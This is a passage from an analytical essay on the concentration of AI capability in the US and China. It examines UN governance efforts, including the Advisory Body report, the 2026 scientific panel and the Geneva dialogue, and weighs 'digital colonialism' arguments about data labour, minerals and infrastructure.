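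In paragraph xv, by contrast, the members write that the concentration of decision-making in the AI technology sector "cannot be justified", without naming any bad result that would follow from it. This is the closest the Advisory Body comes to calling concentration a harm in itself. But the sentence is about who decides within an industry, and it would apply just as well if the leading companies were spread over twenty countries. It appears in the executive summary but not in paragraph 67, where the members make the same case at greater length. In paragraph xvi, they also call it an illusion to think that any state or group of states "could (or should)" control AI, a remark missing from the corresponding paragraph 68. Anyone who reads only the summary will therefore see a less qualified condemnation of concentration than the members give in their chapters.

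Paragraph 10 describes two possible futures, one in which fewer and fewer corporations develop larger and more powerful models, and another in which a variety of small and medium-sized models work together. The members wanted their recommendations to make the second more likely. They therefore preferred less concentrated capability, though they presented it as a way to get more useful applications and acknowledged that it has risks.

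The Advisory Body hardly discusses an AI duopoly. In the executive summary and the chapters that set out the problem, the United States and China never appear as a pair of leading powers. The United States appears in the list of seven insiders, in a diagram of bilateral agreements and in a footnote on AI safety institutes. China appears in a passage about funding, where the Advisory Body reports that companies in low- and middle-income countries received 25% of private capital for AI projects serving the UN's development goals, and that over 90% of that went to China. It also says that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters is in a developing country, which can be true only if China is not counted as a developing country. A UN body has diplomatic reasons not to name the UN's most powerful members, and commentators who cite the report against "the US–China duopoly"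 are adding the two names themselves.

### Equity and effectiveness

The Advisory Body has two arguments for bringing in the absent countries. They support different conclusions about whom to bring in first.

The argument from equity is that people should have a meaningful role in decisions about technology that affects them. This is the all-affected principle, and it applies whether or not the decisions turn out well. In the United Nations press release, which is blunter than the report, a few companies in a few countries develop AI, and its effects may be imposed on most people "without their having any say". The Advisory Body's members also point to results, observing that the subjects that matter most to some regions, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict, seldom reach the agendas of the main initiatives. In paragraph 65,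 they accept that selective membership is understandable while governments are experimenting, but hold that wide representation becomes more important as governance matures.

The argument from effectiveness is that rules with gaps in their coverage will fail. The members warn of arms races, races to the bottom on safety, incidents that cross borders and incompatible standards, and they add in paragraph 69 that selective groups can defeat their own purposes. If the purpose is to keep frontier models safe, this argument is much stronger for inviting China than for inviting Malawi, because the US and Chinese governments could cover nearly all frontier development between them. On grounds of effectiveness alone, the worst gap in the seven initiatives might be China's absence from some of them, and including the 118 countries could be less urgent.

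Footnote 14 gives a good answer to this, which is that the cost of any given level of AI capability keeps falling even as the cost of the most advanced systems rises. A model that only two countries can build this year may be within reach of thirty before long. If governments ever agree on red lines for AI, similar to the ban on human cloning, every country will need to observe them. This justifies including every country eventually, before it gains the capability. But the Advisory Body has to rely on equity to argue that each country should have an equal voice, or that a country that will only ever use AI needs a voice at all.

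### Insiders without AI, and a leader outside

China is not among the seven countries that belong to all seven initiatives. As a G20 member it belongs to at least one, but it could not have belonged to all of them, and the Advisory Body notes the uneven representation "even of leading AI nations". Italy, Germany and Japan belong to all seven, yet Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 includes none from these three countries and 30 from China.

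The countries excluded from AI governance are therefore not always the ones that lack AI capability. The United States has both the capability and the memberships. China has the capability but only some of the memberships, Italy has the memberships but very little capability, and most of the 118 have neither. Membership roughly follows the old division between rich Western-aligned countries and the rest, which predates frontier models and does not depend on China's AI industry.

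Okolo and Raji describe the same pattern with the European Union at the centre. They write that the United States and the EU lead in shaping regulation, and that EU rules spread abroad, forcing Global Majority countries to follow frameworks that often neglect their particular problems and priorities. Legal scholars call this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. A Ghanaian government that objects to living under other countries' AI rules may therefore have more objections to the EU than to China. Okolo and Raji also count companies, including Baidu, as rule-makers because their products set standards in practice. In that sense, China also makes rules for other countries through the products its companies sell or give away.

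This suggests that the complaint about exclusion is only partly about the duopoly. A Ghanaian official could have made most of it in 2019 about the G7 and the OECD. Under the duopoly, however, even the countries that were insiders then now sit in forums that have little control over the technology.

### Seven recommendations and no agency

The Advisory Body proposed seven things:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
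2. a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and others
3. an exchange for AI standards
4. a network of centres to build skills and capacity
5. a global fund for AI
6. a common framework for training data
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

None of these would have authority over a developer or a state. The members considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being. An agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce would first need treaty obligations to enforce, and the members received feedback that nobody had yet made the case for such functions. They also cite the difficulty of building large international institutions. They add that their decision could change if the risks became more acute, and note that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons each led to regimes to limit them.

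That is a reasonable judgment about what was possible in 2024, but the remedy fell well short of the diagnosis. If it is unjustifiable for a few companies to decide, a reporting panel and a dialogue do not solve the problem, because neither changes who decides. Some of the people the Advisory Body consulted saw this and asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth".

### How states voted

UN members took up the first two recommendations. In September 2024, the same month as the report, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation within the wider Pact for the Future. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In a UN statement, Guterres's spokesman said the decision built on the Compact.

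The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States did not call for a vote, although that same day it demanded one on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the coalition in which developing countries negotiate at the UN, and called for their full inclusion in shaping AI governance. Its delegate also warned that the group's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities, particularly capacity-building and meaningful participation.

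Six months later, the United States moved from tolerating the panel to opposing it. It asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay also voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian expert on the list. The other 72 member states did not vote. China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

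The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The objection about competence is worth considering, since the UN has no special expertise in AI and has many other responsibilities. But the second objection is close to the other side's argument, because if AI will determine which countries prosper and which are secure, the countries that expect to lose have more interest in how others govern it.

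China's vote is weaker evidence of its view of concentration than it may seem, and its position is harder to interpret than the American one. Its delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. These requests concern sharing benefits and hearing views. Meeting them would not reduce China's capability or give other states a say in how Chinese companies build their models. A government can sincerely want wider participation at the UN and still expect to remain one of two leaders.

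The resulting panel's members are spread far more evenly across countries than AI technology is. They come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. The United States and China have two members each, together a tenth of the seats. Like the Advisory Body's members, all of the panel's members serve in a personal capacity.

### A $3 billion fund

A week after the vote, Guterres told the AI summit in New Delhi that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", nor left to the whims of a few billionaires (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, 2026). He went further than most of the Advisory Body's report, because he mentioned countries before companies and objected to their deciding, whatever they decide. Again the countries are not named, though most of the audience probably knew which ones he meant.

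Guterres opened the speech with exclusion from decisions about AI, but his practical proposal dealt with lost benefits. He called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to build skills, data, affordable computing power and what the UN calls inclusive ecosystems in developing countries. He warned that without investment, many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age.

Guterres pointed out that $3 billion is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The fund is also small compared with spending on AI. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reproduces figures showing that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were making capital investments at a rate of about $650 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the five companies spend the fund's target amount in less than two days.

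The Advisory Body intended the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", not to close a gap of that size. A floor would help the worst-off countries even as the leaders pulled further ahead. The Body, which had put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, wrote that it was unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries struggle to get.

It is unclear whether the AI fund will raise enough money. The Advisory Body looked at a precedent, the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which pays for work towards the Sustainable Development Goals. Private companies had given it a total of $83,155 since 2017, with nothing in 2023 or in 2024 up to the time of writing. Its digital transformation programme had funded one project, worth $250,000. The AI fund may do better because technology companies gain customers from it, but that motive has also drawn criticism.

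### The scientific panel names the two countries

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The executive summary states that 90% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and China, and that companies in these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The Advisory Body had avoided such statements.

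The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so it doesn't call this distribution unjust. Instead, it lists other harms that concentration could cause: companies with few competitors can charge high prices, countries that tax labour may lose revenue if AI shifts income to capital held abroad, and concentrated capability could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability.

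In one section, the panel argues that the AI divide is also about the capacity to influence how AI develops, and that countries which rely on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access "while losing practical control" over standards, safeguards and local fit. On this view, a country could have excellent AI everywhere and still lack that influence and control. This is the same problem as in the generous duopoly thought experiment, but the scientists on the panel reached it by describing the market.

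The panel also repeats the figure of 118, but credits it to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, and describes the countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". This is a much broader claim than the Advisory Body's, whose count covered seven texts from outside the UN, the last from 2024. By the time the panel published, governments had spent a year negotiating and voting on AI in the General Assembly, and most of the 118 were about to send delegates to Geneva.

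### Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met there on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three scholars on an international law blog, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The UN has 193 members, so even if every absent country was one of the 118, at least ninety or so of the 118 must have attended. Measured by presence alone, the gap the Advisory Body found had mostly closed in two years.

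The common ground among delegates was less encouraging. EJIL: Talk! reviewed the written statements and found that the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye and Japan also left out human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Many participants wanted some coordination of regulation but offered little on where governments could deal with threats to peace and security. The one recurring theme was universal access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern its use at home.

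For years the complaint was that most countries had no say, but when nearly all of them met, they could agree to ask for access. There are decent reasons for that. Access is urgent for a country with failing clinics, it fits the UN's development work, and states that disagree about rights can agree on it. The United States and China can also grant it without giving up any control.

China's representatives seem to have understood this well. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a presentation by Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Song told the Dialogue that uneven development leaves Global South countries without enough capacity to assess models, audit their safety and set standards. He then presented China as the country building this capacity through the UN. A state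 agency can be expected to emphasise such a passage, and Song may have said much else. Still, the presentation is an example of one of the two leading AI countries accurately describing the effects of concentration and offering itself as the remedy.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy for digital technologies, told the meeting that AI is too consequential for a few to shape. When the panel launched its findings, Guterres had warned that every delay in agreeing common rules for AI leaves governments and the public with less influence over where it leads (UN News, 2026). If he is right, a seat will give a country less influence as time passes. The next session is not until May 2027, although the Advisory Body had asked for two sessions a year.

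### Whether a seat gives a say

Britain is the best test of whether a seat brings influence. It belongs to all seven initiatives and hosted one of the summits, yet its AI Security Institute reportedly lost access to Anthropic's models under the US order of June 2026. Membership did not give Britain a say in that decision, so one seat in Geneva seems unlikely to give Zambia more influence.

This is a severe test, since no government consults a conference before issuing an emergency order. Forums are better suited to slower work such as setting technical standards, but most of the slower work in AI also happens out of their reach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Companies therefore make many of the choices about training data, safeguards, release and access internally. Government experts mainly see the test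 results that developers choose to share. Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

A country with advanced AI capability can also have influence without a seat. Chinese companies publish powerful open-weight models without consulting any of the seven clubs, and governments everywhere then have to deal with the consequences. If exclusion were measured by influence over frontier AI, the number of excluded countries would be much closer to 191 than to 118.

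Seats still have some value. The February 2026 vote gave the world a scientific panel that one of the two leading AI powers did not want. In a statement carried by WTOP, Guterres hoped the panel would let all states discuss AI on an equal footing, whatever their technical capacity. Better information can partly achieve this. A ministry with no AI laboratory can now cite a shared assessment when it negotiates with a supplier or drafts a law, whereas it previously had to rely on the supplier's account.

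There is also a benefit in standing. In February the United States had to explain its objection in public, and its closest allies then voted the other way. Anderson's idea of equality rests on a duty to give reasons, and this was a modest form of it. It addresses the complaint of unequal standing more than the complaint of exclusion, because the American government heard the objections and remained free to do as it liked.

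A seat would give countries a real say only if the forum had some power over the developers or the developers regularly attended and cooperated. The panel leans towards securing their cooperation. It calls for continuous dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists, finds the existing venues partial and ad hoc, and regards a UN platform as one promising option. Companies could still leave such a platform, but while they took part they would hear from countries that now learn of their decisions through product announcements.

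### Spreading AI and spreading control

Two weeks after the Dialogue ended, the panel's report drew a sharper criticism than the American one. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN undermines its own warning that a few firms and countries hold too much power over AI by promoting rapid adoption everywhere. That adoption depends on investment, equipment and expertise from those same firms, and it brings them more customers.

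McNeil gives the example of a country that builds its own data centres through its own companies. If the centres use Nvidia chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud software and OpenAI's models, the country gains AI capacity but hardly any control. The proposed fund could have the same effect on a larger scale if technology companies contribute computing time or models instead of money. McNeil sees spreading AI and reducing concentration as different goals. The UN treats absence from the AI economy as the problem, so it keeps proposing entry as the solution. McNeil credits the panel with facing the question more directly than earlier UN documents did, and adds that the concern about concentration had largely dropped out of the Global Digital Compact by the time states adopted it.

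The UN's two expert groups anticipated some of this. The Advisory Body wanted its network of centres to promote bottom-up, open and collaborative AI development, and hoped that the framework for training data would limit further economic concentration. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that a producer cannot revoke an open-weight model, and that sensitive data can stay in the country that uses it. It suggests that coalitions of countries pool money, data and computing power, and argues that regional development would make threats to withdraw compute less coercive. Adopting AI in these ways would make a country less dependent, and McNeil gives too little weight to that difference.

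But other proposals in the same reports are the kind McNeil has in mind. The panel recommends preferential API access and computing credits for local developers, both of which a supplier can cancel. It lists new markets for suppliers among the advantages of wider access. The Advisory Body expected private companies to give the fund computing time and models at below-market cost. Open-weight models reduce dependence only partly, because the leading ones are Chinese and the machines that run them well mostly use American chips. The panel also worries about their safety, since the producer cannot monitor their use or step in when someone misuses them.

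McNeil would prefer governance that redistributes control over the infrastructure, but concedes that the UN cannot adopt binding resolutions to bring that about. This concession weakens the charge of contradiction, because an organisation that can't break up concentrated power might still be right to get useful tools to people who live under it. A clinic should not have to wait until the industry is fairer to get those tools. McNeil's argument does, however, rule out counting each new user as progress against concentration.

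Much then depends on what the fund would buy. Trained engineers and data sets in local languages remain useful if a supplier leaves, although engineers may leave too. Of the items on Guterres's list, "affordable computing power" deserves the most attention, because it could mean either machines that an African university owns or credit with an American cloud company. Credit is cheaper and quicker to provide, but it lasts only as long as the donor chooses.

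## Digital colonialism: what the charge claims and how well it holds

Many critics make a harsher charge than McNeil's complaint that AI can spread to a country without giving it any control. They argue that foreign control of data, labour, infrastructure and platforms repeats the structure of colonial rule, and they call this digital colonialism. The idea is popular. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian counts over 2,000 citations for a 2018 article on "data colonialism" and over 1,000 for another on "digital colonialism". But the people who use these terms disagree about who the coloniser is and what the coloniser takes, and some of them are objecting to something other than an AI duopoly.

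### Three versions of the charge

The sociologist Michael Kwet argues that the coloniser is the United States. Using South Africa as a case study, Kwet (2019) argued in *Digital colonialism* that American multinationals exercise imperial control "at the architecture level", meaning through the software, hardware and network connections on which everything else runs. Kwet's later essay, also called *Digital colonialism*, compares cloud server farms to the heavy machinery of the old empires and data to the raw material. Companies ship the data home, turn it into services and sell those services back. Kwet sees the American state as a partner in this, citing Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure that Microsoft, Google and others had shared information with the National Security Agency.

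Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, make a broader argument. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they argue that a new form of colonialism begins when companies convert people's lives into data for profit. They compare this with the seizure of land that started historical colonialism, and they insist that they mean "colonialism" literally. Data colonialism can therefore happen wherever people live, including in rich countries. *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) applies the idea to the United States itself. They see the coloniser as a whole economic order, with one pole in the West and another in China.

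In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane contrasts traditional colonialism, which governments usually led, with a new kind that Western technology monopolies pursue for profit, though Birhane thinks the line between the two is fuzzy. Birhane argues that these companies take both data and the authority to decide what counts as knowledge. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane objects that the company appointed itself to do this and then presented it as humanitarian aid.

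| Version | Who colonises | What they take | Whom they colonise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwet | American companies, with the American state | Data, cheap labour and rent, through ownership of infrastructure | The Global South |
| Couldry and Mejias | An economic order with poles in China and the West | Human life, in the form of data | Potentially everyone |
| Birhane | Western technology monopolies | Data about Africans, and the power to define their problems | Africa |

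Of the three, only Kwet's version directly opposes the concentration of capability. Couldry and Mejias object to the way companies harvest data, and would still object if companies from fifty countries did it. Birhane writes that the target is a particular business model, not AI itself or even AI from the West. A Western company that behaved differently might satisfy Birhane, although part of the complaint is that monopolies stifle other approaches. Kwet would still object to a well-behaved monopoly, because Kwet wants people in the South to own and control the computing technology they use.

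*Colonialismo digital*, a July 2026 review by García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, found three uses of the term "digital colonialism" in 51 academic studies. Some scholars use colonialism as a metaphor for what technology companies do to their users. Others see a new colonial stage with new victims, who can include former empires. One study, for example, calls Spain an incipient digital colony. A third group studies how the old domination of the same countries continues through digital technology. The reviewers would keep the word "colonialism" for this third use and call the first "data extractivism" and the second "digital coloniality". They cite earlier work by Couldry and Mejias as an example of the first use, though Couldry and Mejias deny that they mean colonialism as a metaphor.

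### From the mine to the finished system

Most versions of the charge describe a cycle in which minerals and data leave poor countries, badly paid workers prepare the data, companies sell the finished systems back to those countries, and foreign owners of infrastructure set the terms. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

**Minerals.** The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies more than 70% of the world's cobalt, according to Kwet. Fourteen Congolese families sued Apple, Tesla, Alphabet, Dell and Microsoft, accusing them of benefiting from child labour in the mines, but an American appeals court ruled for the companies in 2024. Cobalt goes mainly into batteries for cars, phones and computers, so the case has more to do with electronics in general than with AI. Kwet also compares miners' pay in countries rich in lithium, another battery metal, and finds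 that miners earn around $9,000 a month in Australia and between $1,430 and $3,000 in Chile. Since nearly everybody earns more in Australia, this gap is evidence of global inequality but only weak evidence that technology companies control anyone.

Facebook's Free Basics programme gave people in poor countries free access to a limited part of the internet. Salami, a consultant in Lagos, cites it as a case of extraction in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development*, because it let Facebook collect large amounts of information about what those people did online. Salami reports that 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws, but only 26 had an authority to enforce them. More than half of these countries therefore had no specialised regulator to act against a company that collected too much data.

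It is harder to tell how much African data contributes to AI. Okolo and Raji make nearly the opposite complaint, that the data behind the leading models often underrepresents the Global Majority. Both complaints can be true, since a company can collect too much of a Kenyan's browsing history for advertising and too little Kikuyu text for its language model. But only the first is extraction, and fixing the second would require more data to leave Kenya or more models to be built there.

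Sometimes the data travels the other way, from consumers around the world to workers in Kenya. Two Swedish newspapers, working with Kenyan journalists, found that contract workers in Nairobi review and label footage from people who wear Meta's AI glasses, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. The footage included private bathroom visits (HapaKenya, 2026).

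**Labour** is the best-documented step. Sama, a San Francisco company, employs people in East Africa to label training data for AI models, and until 2023 it also had them moderate social media content. Sama has over 3,000 workers in Kenya, according to Fairwork (2025), an assessment by an Oxford research project. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, or about $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week.

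Sama has long defended its pay, saying in an earlier statement quoted by BigDATAwire that it paid workers $210 to $323 a month, more than double the Kenyan minimum wage and well above a living wage. Fairwork agrees about the minimum wage but not about the living wage, because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. Fairwork gave the company 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023, partly because it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its earlier promises. Fairwork's researchers interviewed only 32 workers, and Sama did not let them visit its sites or survey its whole staff.

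*Life After Meta* (2026), a survey by the labour research group WageIndicator and Kenya's Data Labelers Association, had similar results. Women reported earning about 21,850 shillings (roughly $170) in the previous month, and men about 26,100 ($200). Most earned at least the minimum wage for comparable jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover both living costs and the costs of self-employment. These proportions are rough because the survey had only 57 respondents, who all volunteered to take part at a time when many feared for their jobs.

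AI companies pay contractors more for each worker than the worker receives. According to BusinessDay, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker on an earlier contract, and the workers got about $2. Sama had to cover its other costs from the difference, but the low pay in Nairobi evidently wasn't due only to how much OpenAI would spend. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers, about thirteen times Sama's minimum.

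Workers have little power to demand a larger share. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that employers can easily replace anyone who leaves because so many people want the work. In April 2026 Meta ended its contract with Sama, which led Sama to issue redundancy notices to 1,108 people, roughly a third of its Kenyan staff. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* attributes the cuts to the sector's reliance on a few foreign clients.

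**Finished systems.** Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments when Kwet wrote. It trained teachers to use its software and proposed that the national department collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", from school into adulthood. Pupils who grow up with one company's products tend to become its customers, and some become programmers who know only those products. Birhane repeats an older estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of its software, which leaves local programmers to write extensions for foreign packages.

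But the phrase "sold back" oversimplifies the cycle. Computer Weekly reports that many of the products Kenyan data workers help build are not available in Kenya. Their work goes into systems for richer markets, while the Kenyan government buys systems that Kenyans may have had no part in building.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta have both built undersea internet cables to Africa. The Mozilla Foundation, presenting a study by Esther Mwema and Birhane, writes that these projects let the two companies own infrastructure carrying up to 95% of the continent's internet traffic. This is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which lists several older cables along both coasts and notes that their ownership varies. Even Meta's cable, 2Africa, belongs to a consortium that includes Telecom Egypt and China Mobile. Mwema and Birhane also point out that the cables follow old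 slave-trading routes. The overlap is painful, but any cable from Europe to West Africa would run down the same coast.

A better argument for the charge concerns who pays for internet cables. The Conversation reports that public bodies and private companies used to finance most cables together, but Alphabet, Meta and Huawei now finance more of them, and poorer countries often have little choice but to accept their conditions. A new cable brings faster connections but also gives its owners a say in how a country connects to the rest of the world.

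### Dependence, bad bargains and colonial rule

Much of this is ordinary trade dependence, in which a country needs something it cannot make. Nearly every airline buys its large jets from Boeing or Airbus and relies on them for spare parts. This dependence on a duopoly is sometimes expensive, but nobody calls it colonialism. The seller may charge too much, but it does not usually decide how the buyer's country runs its schools.

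Unequal exchange is a different complaint, about price. According to unequal exchange theory, a low-wage country that trades at market prices gives up more hours of work than it gets back. In data labelling, for example, a labeller earning $16 an hour can buy thirteen hours of work at Sama's minimum with one hour's pay. This complaint would be weaker if Sama's clients paid much more and the money reached the workers, even if the same American companies still owned all the models.

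The word "colonialism" adds something only if outsiders also shape how a society works, on terms its members cannot effectively change. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo quote, proposes a demanding test. Anyone who claims to have found colonial patterns should look for new institutions on the Western model, the adoption of a coloniser's language, and the replacement of local systems of knowledge and work.

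By that standard, the lithium wages are not evidence of colonialism, and the labelling wages are only partial evidence, though foreign clients largely decide how the labelling work is organised. Microsoft's place in South African schools comes closer, because it affects what children learn and what the state knows about them. Okolo and Raji use "technological colonialism" for a related problem, in which countries must rely on systems that are trained on Western data and fit local conditions badly. A bad fit alone makes a system a poor product, but the charge of colonialism is stronger if a hospital or court has to change its practices to suit the software.

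### Four hard cases

By Kwet's argument, a ministry that downloads a free open-weight model and runs it locally has little to fear. Kwet admires free software because people can study, change and share it, and blames cloud services for taking those freedoms away by running the programs on the company's computers. A downloaded model restores much of that freedom. The ministry also pays no rent, and its data stays on its own machines.

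The communication scholar Toussaint Nothias warns in NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics* that we should never "conflate free of charge and free". The warning fits Free Basics, which cost nothing and left Facebook in control. It applies less to a model on the ministry's own disks, although the ministry probably cannot see what data went into it or afford to train a replacement. Birhane's worry about imported values also remains. Badly paid people may have labelled the training data, and the ministry's independence does not repair that wrong to them.

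A Chinese-built data centre is harder to judge because the answer depends on who runs it afterwards. If the government owns the building, controls access and employs its own engineers, it has only bought a building from a foreign contractor. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* describes a worse, hypothetical case in which a Latin American government buys cameras and predictive policing software on generous credit. When citizens ask about false matches, officials reply that the code is a trade secret. The officials cannot challenge the vendor without risking the finance and future updates, so foreign engineers have partly decided what the police treat as a risk. Guilherme Schneider, the consultant who wrote the piece, describes the supplier as "a Chinese or Western consortium", and the harm to someone wrongly identified is the same in either case.

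Definitions of digital colonialism differ on whether an Indian firm in Africa could be guilty of it. Airtel Africa, which India's Bharti group controls, runs mobile networks in 14 African countries. Birhane describes lenders on the continent who judge borrowers by their browsing history, location and other phone data. If an Indian company did the same, a borrower in Lusaka would lose as much privacy as to an American one. Kwet's definition would not cover this, and neither would one limited to the former imperial powers, since Britain ruled India too. Couldry and Mejias can include it because they allow for intermediate players between the two poles. A defender of the narrower definitions could call it exploitation without colonialism. I think that reply is reasonable, but it means the borrower's complaint does not depend on whether the practice is called colonialism.

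Kenya's government, for example, invites foreign suppliers. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services, according to Fairwork, and parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labour and human rights violations. Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labelers Association, complains in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that governments in the Global South are giving away their educated workforce without fighting to protect it.

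The invitation is good evidence against the claim that Americans forced this industry on Kenya. It does not address the position of the workers, who did not sign the contracts and whose bargaining power the bill would weaken. The invitation also does not make Kenya a colony, because the Kenyan state can withdraw it. Thirty-five workers have gone to court over the bill. On 31 March 2026 the country's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation into Meta's glasses, whereas a colonial official in Nairobi could not have opened an investigation against London. HapaKenya reports speculation that Meta ended its contract with Sama because of the scrutiny. This is unconfirmed, but if it is true, Kenya had the legal authority to act, and using it hurt about 1,100 of its workers.

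### Conquest, elites and benefits

The most common objection is that digital platforms have expanded without conquest. Segura and Waisbord argue that this expansion is not colonialist because it lacks brutal physical violence. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial methods always varied, and that colonial rulers came to rely on law and scientific record-keeping instead of force. They see the core of colonialism as the claim of a few people to the resources of the whole world.

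This reply is only half convincing. Colonial law and record-keeping came after conquest and depended on it. A villager who defied the district officer could expect soldiers, while someone who deletes Facebook faces no such threat. The history shows that colonial rule can function without constant violence, but not that it can function without any. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo argue instead that the violence continues, citing conflicts around mines, data centres and dumps for electronic waste. This is a stronger reply for minerals, but it doesn't apply to the harvesting of data.

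Historians also object that the comparison gets empires wrong. Slobodian points out that empires governed through local middlemen, known as compradors, and traded as well as plundered. A picture of foreign colonisers and native victims leaves out the ministers, contractors and investors in poor countries who profit from the arrangement. Casilli similarly warns against treating people in former colonies as merely passive. Kwet mentions only in passing that technology companies work with "corporate and state elites in the South". Overlooking these elites matters in practice because, if Kenyan legislators shield employers from lawsuits, replacing the American employers with Kenyan ones will not help the workers much.

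Slobodian adds that people like these products and often benefit from them. More than half of Americans hold shares in technology companies, directly or through pensions and other funds, so they profit from the harvesting of their own data. This is a serious problem for Couldry and Mejias, who count the American user among the colonised, but much less of one for Kwet. A data worker in Nairobi earning $238 a month is unlikely to hold Nvidia shares through a pension, and this difference from the American user is a reason to keep the older division between North and South.

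It is also somewhat awkward that, of the 51 studies of digital colonialism in the Spanish review, 36 had lead authors working in the Global North and 45 were in English. But *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) shows that digital rights activists from the Global South have helped develop the idea. Where the researchers work does not make their arguments wrong, though it may help explain why most of the examples involve American companies.

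### Whether the charge fits China

Kwet thinks it mostly does not. Kwet calls the United States the "supreme tech empire" and considers it misleading to present China as an equal. Kwet cites figures from the economist Sean Starrs showing that American companies earn 76% of the world's profits in software and IT services, while Chinese companies earn 10%. Most Chinese technology companies dominate only at home, with exceptions such as Huawei's 5G equipment, Hikvision's cameras and TikTok. Kwet also lists Chinese workers who label data among the exploited.

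The judgement still holds for compute and capital, where China remains a distant second. It is now much weaker for models, since Chinese developers lead in open-weight downloads. It also leaves out minerals. Most of the world's refined cobalt comes from China, so cobalt mined in the Congo usually goes there before it reaches any American company.

Couldry and Mejias treat China as one of the two centres of the new order, and they fault Kwet for saying little about Chinese companies in Africa. Yet they admitted in 2021 that research on China's efforts there still had to be done. Calzati (2021) argues in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* that their idea of colonialism is too fixed and neglects historical and material roots, and reworks several of their main claims with China particularly in mind.

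Other writers apply the charge to China without changing the definition. Salami borrows a definition that mentions only Western technology companies, then raises Huawei's role in Kenya's 4G network as a long-term concern about foreign influence. Birhane writes about Western monopolies, but one example, facial recognition in Harare, involves Chinese technology. CCCB Lab's *Countering Digital Colonialism* includes China more deliberately, presenting American corporate power and China's Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital projects abroad, as the two unattractive options.

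The disagreement is mainly about whether colonialism means a particular history or a structure of control. By the historical definition, China is a poor candidate, since foreign powers occupied parts of it in the nineteenth century and it never ruled Africa. But the United States hardly ruled Africa either, and it qualifies only as an heir to the European empires. The structural definition fits the evidence better, and it covers both countries wherever their companies or governments control how another society works. Under that definition, the charge has to be proved case by case. For China, the strongest cases are likely to be surveillance systems and telecoms networks that the vendor continues to run, while a Chinese model that anyone can download is one of the weakest.

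### Who uses the word

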